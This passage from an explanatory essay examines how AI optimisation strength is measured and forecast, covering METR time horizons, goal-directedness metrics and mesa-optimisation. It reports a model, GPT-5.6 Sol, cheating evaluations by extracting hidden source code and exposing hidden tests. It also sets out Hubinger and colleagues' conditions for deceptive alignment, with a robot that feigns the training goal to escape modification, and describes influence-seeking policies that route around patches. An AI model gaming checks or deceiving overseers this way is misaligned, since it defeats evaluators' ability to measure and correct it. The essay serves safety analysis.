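The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can simulate, and V(π, μ) is the agent's value in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen reference computer. Simple environments therefore count for more. An environment with a 10-digit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-digit program about one in a million. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

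Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for everything. Hibbard objects that even an exact score would rank agents differently depending on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter knew that this choice could matter, but pointed out that changing the computer changes every K(μ) by no more than some fixed number of digits. Hibbard showed that changes within that limit can still alter the ranking.

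Someone who wants chess to dominate the score can build a reference computer that runs the chess environment when given the one-digit program "1", and make every other environment's program start with eleven zeros. Each digit in a program halves its environment's weight, so chess has a weight of 1/2 and all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048. A chess program with a value of 0.9 at chess and 0 everywhere else then scores 0.45, while an agent with a value of 0.8 at chess and 1 everywhere else scores at most 0.4005. Hibbard proved that the same construction works for any environment and can make the combined weight of the others as small as one likes.

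Changing how the environments are weighted can even put AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, below another agent, though AIXI has the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference computer. Hibbard describes an environment built from a table of AIXI's possible moves. For a set number of steps, it gives AIXI no reward and gives some other agent the full reward. If that environment has most of the weight and the early steps count most, the other agent can score higher.

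Giving every environment the same weight doesn't solve the problem. Hibbard gave equal weight to all environments that have a fixed number of internal states and never repeat one. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives a high reward for some action in some state, the collection includes others that are identical except that they give a low reward for it. An agent can't work out from what it has seen which of these environments it is in, so learning brings no advantage.

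Hibbard concluded that a useful measure needs environments in which the past is a guide to the future. He suggested using programs in an ordinary programming language as the environments, with numbers for actions and observations and a minimum and maximum program length. This would make the measure less arbitrary, but someone would still have to choose the language and the length limits. Measuring breadth requires a choice of environments and weights, much as counting bits requires a choice of baseline.

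Which current AI model ranks as stronger also depends on the type of work being tested. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the software tests alone.

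### The length of the tasks a system can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by how long a person takes to do the same work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

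To estimate a horizon, METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. It then runs the model on each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

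This measure needs no baseline probabilities or theory of what the model is doing. It does need a rule for what counts as success, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same software.

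METR normally counts cheating as failure, and this gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks had no data left and the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

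The scoring rule also affects the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest figure, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. A test is a proxy for the ability to do the work, and a solution that cheats it is an exploit. The lowest figure estimates how well the model does the tasks as METR intended them, and the highest estimates how well it gets the test to record a pass. Cheating should count as failure when measuring whether the model can do a week of honest programming, but ignoring successful cheating would understate the model's strength if the concern is what it might do to get a high score.

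METR believes the wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so neither figure is necessarily a fixed property of the model.

Long horizons are hard to measure even without cheating. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and the best models now complete some of METR's hardest tasks. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had clearly improved on earlier models, but it was unclear by how much.

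In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports fast progress in skills that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, but that figure can't be compared directly with Sol's figures from June because the tasks changed.

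Models did worse where success was hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a week on programs that a computer can check and still fail at much shorter tasks that need judgement.

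Equal steps on METR's scale are not equal gains in strength either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Horizons can rank two models, but a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as strong.

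A more basic criticism is that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of the differences. A computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. He concludes that the horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace many workers.

Figures from inside OpenAI support part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A rough extrapolation from these rates puts the 50% horizon at about two hours, far below the week reported for METR's tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some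 of the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

Witkin has a good case against using the chart to predict the length of real research tasks an AI can complete. But the two figures don't contradict each other, since they average over different tasks, and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates. The horizon is reasonable evidence about tasks similar to METR's, so Witkin goes too far if he means that it has no predictive use. It is much weaker evidence about work that involves other people, unclear goals or mistakes with serious consequences.

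### What the result cost

A time horizon also leaves out what the AI spent. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. This resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion of dividing bits by resources, but it uses a measured improvement instead of bits and counts all costs in dollars.

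The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, but called this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an entry that people had already refined many times. GPT-5.5 made the entry about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains from two older models were random noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best model was cheaper than people only for small improvements. One contest can't establish how the models would compare on other research.

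The table includes Yudkowsky's bits for comparison. The third column gives cases where a measure's ranking of systems differs from another measure's, or changes when one of its inputs changes.

| Measure | What it requires | When rankings differ | What it could help predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | A ranking of outcomes and their baseline probabilities | The chooser that picks essays by their first word is far below the best of a thousand in bits, but above it by KL divergence | Whether a system can reach outcomes of a known rarity |
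| KL divergence | The probabilities of outcomes with and without the optimiser | A model trained by reinforcement learning can be much further from the baseline than a best-of-n chooser with the same score | How common a behaviour that is rare in the baseline could become |
| Legg and Hutter's intelligence | The agent's value in every computable environment, and a reference computer | A chess program beats a versatile agent if the reference computer favours chess | Success on unfamiliar problems, if the weights match the problems it will meet |
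| Time horizon | Tasks timed on people, and a rule for what counts as success | GPT-5.6 Sol is level with Claude Opus 4.6 if cheating fails, and far above it if cheating passes | Success on similar tasks with checkable answers |
| Expenditure horizon | The cost of the same improvement for a person and for an AI | An AI that finishes long tasks at great expense has a long time horizon but a low expenditure horizon | Whether an AI or a person would make a given improvement more cheaply |

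## Predicting a system from its goal or from its mechanism

A forecaster can predict what a system will do from its mechanism, meaning its parts, habits and limits, or from its goal, by assuming that the system will reach it. Predicting from the goal works well for strong optimisers but poorly for weak ones, so the forecaster has to judge the system's strength before choosing a method.

### Knowing the result but not the steps

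In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them, even though he believes Kasparov is better. That belief only affects his prediction of the outcome, which is that Kasparov will probably win.

The drive to the airport, the example that Demski borrowed, works the same way. Yudkowsky would predict the arrival just as confidently if his friend lived elsewhere in the city and took different streets. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city, but he doesn't need a map himself.

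Some readers objected that results are often easier to predict than steps even without an optimiser. A pinball bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole at the bottom. A commenter under *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* added that nobody can predict a single coin toss, but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. In both cases, though, someone who knows the chances for each bounce or toss can add them up to predict the result without mentioning a goal. By contrast, Yudkowsky's guesses about single chess moves are the same for both players, so adding them up would predict an even game. Another commenter noted that water never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later, whereas a driver may head away from the airport to reach a motorway.

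One reader found this unremarkable because every control system behaves this way. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The system takes whatever action the circumstances require, so the result varies less than the actions do.

That explanation also shows when the method fails. Suppose someone leaves a window open in a hard frost and the heater is too small to keep the room warm. The 20°C setting no longer predicts the temperature, and you have to calculate it from the heater's output and the heat lost through the window. Similarly, a chess beginner wants to win as much as Kasparov does, but it is more useful to know that the beginner brings the queen out too early and overlooks attacks by knights.

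The essay chooser example lets us quantify how little knowing a weak optimiser's goal helps predict its output. Keeping the best of ten essays makes any given essay at most ten times as likely as it was under the writing program alone. Someone who has read a hundred of the program's essays but knows nothing about the grader will probably forecast the result better than someone who knows only the grader. Keeping the best of a million can make an essay up to a million times as likely, and the grader's preferences then matter far more.

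### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had distinguished these methods decades earlier, calling each one a stance. A forecaster taking the physical stance applies the laws of nature to what a thing is made of. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope. A forecaster taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing works as its maker intended. In an example from Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, you could work out from a clockwork clock's parts that it will show five o'clock in 15 minutes, but it is much easier to assume that it keeps time.

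A forecaster who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett's main example is a chess computer. Someone who knows the program in detail can predict its moves from its design, but its human opponents usually can't, so they assume it will find a good move.

The design stance relies on a system working as designed, so it leads to wrong predictions about a broken clock. The intentional stance also leads to wrong predictions when a system is bad at getting what it wants. In these cases, a forecaster has to go back to the system's design or its physics.

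Dennett also held that a system counts as having beliefs and desires if the intentional stance, which treats it as rational, predicts much of its behaviour reliably. He required nothing more of its internal workings. This seems to make having a goal depend on who is watching. The Lancaster University notes include his reply, which imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict the ink marks on a stock exchange's tape days in advance, without thinking of the brokers as wanting anything. Dennett held that they would still miss something real, because following one particular set of particles doesn't reveal that different brokers making different phone calls could have produced the same closing price.

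*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that the goal must unite facts that the mechanism leaves separate. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one switch that responds to temperature accounts for everything it does. The condition suggests testing whether a system reaches the same result by other means when its usual one is unavailable.

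### Comparing the two descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's condition into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal and the assumption that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Each description gives a probability to the exact actions that an observer has seen. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

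P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

Suppose a car passes six junctions where it can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and each time it takes the best way to the airport. A driver who is going to the airport and chooses correctly 90% of the time would do this with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53. A driver who chooses at random would do it with probability (1/3)⁶ = 0.0014. If these are the only possibilities and were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 387 to 1 that the driver is going to the airport.

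Now suppose the observer doesn't know the destination and considers 100 places equally likely, and that the other 99 would have required quite different turns. The probability of the car's turns under the agent description falls to 0.0053, and the odds fall to about 4 to 1 in favour of the agent. Suppose also that the six turns went left, right, left, right, left, right, and that the observer had given 2% of the weight among devices to a car that always alternates in this way. That rule predicts the turns perfectly, so their probability under the device description rises to 0.021, and the odds are now about 4 to 1 in favour of the device. The car's actions are the same in all three cases, but the result also depends on which goals and rules the observer considers, so Orseau and colleagues call it a subjective probability.

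They tested the method on an object moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. Under the agent description, the object's goal was one of the balloons, and under the device description, it reacted only to its own last move and to whatever was in the cell in front of it. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description gave its exact moves a probability of about one in 82,000 and the device description gave them one in 77 million, so the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device.

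A poor route to a difficult target also counted as evidence of a goal. The object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds that it was an agent were still about 98,000 to 1. Even a rather inefficient optimiser can therefore be easier to predict from its goal than from its mechanism.

A description can be the more probable of the two and still predict badly. After 100 random moves, the device description had a probability of 92%, although both descriptions had predicted the moves badly. The result can also change if the observer considers more kinds of agent. In another test, the object turned away from one balloon before reaching it and went to a different one. Describing the object as an agent with a single fixed goal explained this much worse than describing it as a device, but describing it as an agent that occasionally changed its goal explained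 it much better.

For systems outside the grid, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter descriptions more weight. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. For a thermostat, the goal and the mechanism are about equally simple to describe. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that proposes good moves without looking ahead. Describing the network's mechanism would take an enormous list of numbers, but describing its goal of winning takes only a few words. Because the network doesn't search, it would not be an optimiser under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but its goal still predicts what it does.

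### How much a goal improves the forecast

*Agents and Devices* estimates which description is more probable. MacDermott and colleagues proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming a particular goal. For each level of success at that goal, the method takes the policy that reaches the level but is otherwise as random as possible. It then subtracts the accuracy of random guessing from the accuracy of whichever policy best predicts what the system did. For a single decision, these policies follow the same formula as the Boltzmann optimiser, so the method in effect finds the power k that best fits the system.

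In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. Assuming the mouse wants cheese therefore improves the forecast by 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, the improvement is 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its moves equally well.

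MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one side. As they made the policies more random, the score fell towards zero. They then used only optimal policies and widened the goal area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because more behaviours would have reached it, so reaching it was weaker evidence that a policy was optimising for it.

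When the algorithm had to work out the goal itself, the score stayed high. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour also fitted a narrower goal of reaching only those squares. The narrower goal predicts behaviour very well on that grid, but it would mislead a forecaster if someone blocked the nearest squares. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure describes behaviour under the observed conditions, and that the score can change if those conditions change.

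The observer also has to choose what the goal could be about. Any system that acts consistently gets the maximum score if the goal is about its own actions, so it would mean little to say that a language model aims at the text it writes. A low score may mean only that the observer tried the wrong target.

### Ability possessed and ability used

The mouse's score of 0.19 could come from a poor sense of smell or from a weak interest in cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has for the goal it has been given, and calculate it as:

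(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and the model could build one of 18 cm if it fully used its abilities. If it builds one of 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3, whereas a clumsy model that fully uses its abilities scores 1.

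To find the best result a model's abilities allow, the researchers tested each skill separately. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times and average the results. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated the height of one block when that was its whole task, then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated every block that accurately. Other tasks required the models to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height, or to build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text.

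They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them.

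High ability did not guarantee that a model would use it fully. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. No model did that larger task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for using their abilities, because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but stayed well below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

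The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the calculation assumes that a model tries harder on a short test of one skill than on a long task. Companies may also have trained the models to finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. The eight models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the experiment shows that testing each skill separately and assuming full effort can overestimate a model's results.

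Even when a model nearly always succeeds, its goal doesn't fully predict its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square on a grid that it could see in full. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

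They then put a key on the grid. When the model needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of its few wasted moves, 75% went towards the key. On another grid, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than without the key. The goal predicted where the model would usually end up, and its attraction to keys predicted most of its wasted moves on the grid without a door.

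Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the model's estimates of its own position and the goal's. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This suggests that some apparent mistakes are sensible moves given an inaccurate map, and that a forecaster who can read the map may predict moves that they couldn't predict from the goal alone.

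### Where forecasting from a goal breaks down

Someone who knows that the friend drives well, but not that he is going to the airport, can predict only that he will get where he wants to go. Watching his route can reveal the destination, but it may do so too late to be useful. When the object on the grid changed its target, the calculation by Orseau and colleagues identified the green balloon as the new target only after the object had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

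Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour is harder when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or is bad at following a scent. A clever rival bluffs better, so a strong optimiser's behaviour may reveal less about its goal than a weak one's. Even without knowing a strong optimiser's goal, we can still guess that it will probably seek money, information and allies, because these are useful for many purposes.

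Knowing a system's goal is no help in forecasting outside the area in which the system is strong. Yudkowsky limited his forecast about Kasparov to the chess board, and Kasparov's skill at chess doesn't help predict whether he will catch his flight. One can expect a chess program to win from a good position but not to stop someone from unplugging the computer, even though an unplugged computer can't win. The program's mechanism explains why, since it chooses only among legal chess moves. A forecast must also take the opponent into account. Mr. G is a strong player who wants to win, but a forecast based only on his goal and skill would be wrong whenever he plays Kasparov.

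The best move may also be one that the forecaster would never think of. Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion for chess. If Yudkowsky could always predict Kasparov's next move, he could play it himself and would be as good as Kasparov. The argument doesn't rule out predicting the obvious moves or the result of the game.

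But a forecast of the result covers only what the forecaster thought to include. "We will reach the airport" is still true if the friend drives through every red light. It was easy to predict that a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol would get many of METR's tasks marked as correct, but harder to foresee that it would extract hidden source code to do so. A list of the files the model could open might have been more useful for predicting the extraction than a better estimate of the model's strength.

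## Which failures a weak optimiser can be assumed to lack

People often trust a system because of what it can't do. They reason, for example, that a spam filter won't deceive its owner because deception requires some understanding of what the owner believes. This inference has two premises, that the failure requires certain abilities and that the system lacks them. If both are true, the system will not fail in that way.

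Ruling out a failure because a system lacks certain abilities requires checking that the failure actually needs them. Lists of required abilities tend to come from imagining how a person would bring the failure about. A student who gets top marks without learning the subject must know a good deal about how the exam works, but a program can get top marks without doing the task because a search process tried a great many versions of it and kept the ones that scored well.

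The argument comes up mainly for four failures, which differ in what they need:

| Failure | What it needs | Does it need a strong optimiser? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | An exploit that scores above honest solutions, and that the system or its training process can reach | Only if exploits are rare or hard to reach |
| Seeking money, access or computing power that nobody asked for | Knowledge that these things are useful, and effort now for a benefit later | Yes in an unfamiliar setting, no if past selection rewarded gathering them |
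| Deceiving an overseer | A goal that the overseer would correct, a model of what the overseer checks, and an expectation that the checks will end | Yes if the system has to work out a plan, no if selection favours whatever passes the checks |
| Plain error | A task that the system can get wrong | No, and weakness makes it more likely |

A system proven too weak to deceive anyone could still delete the wrong file, because ordinary mistakes require no special ability.

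Gathering resources doesn't always require foresight. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which small self-copying programs compete for processor time. Programs that run faster leave more copies, so after many generations the survivors are good at getting processor time, even though none of them needs to represent what that time is for. Foresight becomes necessary where gathering resources has never brought an advantage before.

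### Counting the tries

Suppose that exploits are much rarer than in the essay example, at one option in a million, and that they again score highest. A system that examines n options at random misses them all with probability 0.999999ⁿ, so its chance of finding one is:

P(exploit found) = 1 − 0.999999ⁿ

This gives a 0.1% chance of finding the exploit in a search of 1,000 options, 9.5% for 100,000 and 63% for a million. A developer who runs the 1,000-option search once can reasonably ignore the exploit. But a thousand runs, with fresh options each time, examine a million options in total, so the chance that at least one run finds the exploit is 63%.

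Many weak runs can be safer than one strong run, depending on how the harm arises. The single search of a million options returns one result, which is the exploit 63% of the time. The thousand small searches return a thousand results, of which one, on average, is the exploit. The small searches are therefore far safer when the harm depends on the typical result, as it does for a teacher who wants a good essay. They are as dangerous as the single search when one exploit is enough to do the damage, for example by wiping a company's records.

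The difference also disappears if someone keeps only the highest-scoring of the thousand results, because that is the same as choosing the best of the million. A company does this, without thinking of it as a search, when it tries many versions of a product and keeps the one with the best sales figures.

The calculation assumes the runs are independent. A thousand copies of a program that all examine the same 1,000 options amount to a single search. Someone may also remove the exploit after it first turns up, which protects the later runs.

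The count of tries should include those made before anyone used the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that most plants only carry out rules that evolution selected. Similarly, a trained program may do no searching in use and still return an exploit found during training, so its own weakness is poor evidence about the strength of the process that produced it.

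People usually don't know how rare the exploits are, and their guesses can be badly wrong. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici used evolution to set the controls of two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They wanted to see whether evolution would find the textbook solution, in which each light sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers smoothly. Many of the evolved robots spun towards the light in loops instead. A very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, whereas only a tiny share produce the textbook solution, which needs a delicate balance. Spinning worked well, so it wasn't an exploit, but someone who judged rarity by what engineers find natural would have wrongly expected spinning to be the rarer solution.

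An exploit can be much easier to find than an honest solution. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a ship. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. The controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing. Even the weakest optimiser anyone would realistically use would have found this exploit.

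### Good behaviour that depends on a limit

Even when weakness prevents a failure, it may do so only temporarily. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained system a mesa-optimiser if it searches for options that serve an objective. Training selects the system by its behaviour, so its objective can differ from the one that training rewards. They describe a possible case called suboptimality alignment, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves well because of an error or limit in its reasoning.

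Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans diligently and gets a good score. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it no longer has a reason to clean. In a case they consider more realistic, a system could pursue its objective through a simple strategy that its designers would like or a complicated one that they would not. The system uses the simple strategy until it has run long enough to come up with the complicated one.

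This failure differs from the harmful mistakes of a system that has the right objective. Greater ability should improve that system, but it would make the cleaning robot useless. Before the upgrade, the two systems can be impossible to tell apart. A developer who watches the robot clean a thousand rooms would see the same result whether its objective was right or wrong, and watching a thousand more would not help. A good record is evidence about the system at its present strength, and a better model of the world may end the good behaviour even if the objective stays the same.

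Deceiving an overseer takes foresight as well as a wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a system deceptively aligned if it pursues the training objective only as a means to its own ends. In their example, training rewards a robot on a nine-square grid for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first round, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Short-sightedness helps the designers here, because a robot that could not look beyond the current round would go straight to B and training could correct it.

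They propose three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The system has an objective that extends across the changes made in training.
2. It can model the fact that something is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

A system without a lasting objective has no incentive to influence how training changes it. If it has no model of the selection process, it has no reason to give up anything in the present round. If it expects the threat of modification to last forever, it gains nothing by behaving well temporarily.

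The conditions require different amounts of strength. Hubinger and colleagues think it is unclear what would produce a lasting objective, but a training task might encourage one if actions in one round had permanent effects on later rounds. Even a system with quite modest abilities might learn about the selection process, because that knowledge could come in small pieces that each improve its score. A system could also read about its situation, as a program that forecasts technology shares might if its data covered current AI. A system might need to be much more advanced to work out its situation by reflecting on why it receives these particular tasks.

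The expectation that modification will end is harder for a system to acquire, because the system can't easily discover it by trial and error. It would have to start out giving the idea some probability or infer it by abstract reasoning, which might require a relatively advanced system. A system that wrongly expects to be free to act soon might also deceive its overseers.

Hubinger and colleagues offered these conditions as theory and thought that the systems of 2019 produced no dangerous mesa-optimisers. Only tests of today's far stronger models can show how often they deceive. The conditions give good reason to expect that a system without foresight will not feign good behaviour while it waits for a chance to act otherwise. But they describe deception by a system that plans, and other processes can produce behaviour that looks much the same from outside.

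### Closing one route to a failure

Demski makes a more general objection in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He observed that readers of Hubinger and colleagues often mistook the paper's examples for the whole problem. For instance, the paper compares training with evolution, and one person concluded that mesa-optimisers could arise only in systems under pressure to pursue goals, and not in networks trained only to predict, such as GPT. Demski replied that refuting an argument for why something might happen doesn't show that it won't. Safety requires an argument that it won't, and he thinks nobody has one, because nobody knows when mesa-optimisers arise.

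His own case for concern is that a powerful search might return a harmful mesa-optimiser. A rich enough set of possible programs contains some, even if they are a tiny fraction. The search keeps only the programs that score very well, and some of the harmful ones do.

Suppose that training chooses among a million programs, of which ten are harmful and 100 get top scores. A random choice from the whole million is harmful 0.001% of the time. If five of the harmful programs are among the top scorers, a random choice from those 100 is harmful 5% of the time. If none of them are, choosing from the top scorers removes the danger completely. The rarity of harmful programs is therefore reassuring only if there is also a reason to think that they score badly.

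Demski also doubts that limiting a program's running time would help. Suppose a harmful action requires a billion-step calculation, such as recovering a password, and the designers allow a traffic-control program only 1,000 steps a second. If the program can store partial results, it can spread the calculation over a million seconds and finish in under 12 days. The limit therefore only delays the calculation, unless the designers also wipe the program's memory between decisions.

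Demski is right that a guarantee needs more than a list of failed arguments for danger. Such a list is still useful to someone who only wants a probability. If a failure can happen in three known ways and a system's weakness rules out all of them, the failure is less likely, but its probability can't fall below the chance that it happens in a way nobody has thought of.

A flaw has to be rarer to be safely ignored if something is searching for it. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Ben Pace contrasts systems that do what their owners want in ordinary conditions with systems that keep doing so when a powerful optimiser searches for ways to exploit them. If one input in a million triggers a flaw, a thousand ordinary uses will probably never trigger it, but an attacker who can try many millions of inputs will almost certainly find it.

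An attacker can exploit a flaw without understanding it. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas in which programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One program, produced by evolution, came to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include the new position, ran out of memory and crashed, which lost them the match. Although these opponents were useful players, they were not secure against a process that had no concept of memory or crashing.

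Pace worries mostly about attackers inside the system. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argues that once training searches over policies that understand the world well enough, any policy that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well in training is a good way to gain influence. Patching each problem as it appears may only move it elsewhere. Pace compares this to prisoners who dig their tunnel from the next office when staff start watching the first.

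A commenter replied that developers can try to avoid creating powerful adversaries. They would then need very low failure rates, which are easier to achieve than security against something actively looking for a weakness. The reply is convincing for a system that really is weak, because Christiano's argument depends on policies with a detailed understanding of the world. But hackers or stronger AI systems can still find a weak system's rare flaws.

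### Organisms that behaved differently under test

A process with no understanding can produce failures that look like cunning, even though these seem the safest failures to assume a weak optimiser lacks. Lehman and colleagues give several cases from digital evolution, in which a computer copies small programs or designs with random changes and only some copies survive, often according to a score.

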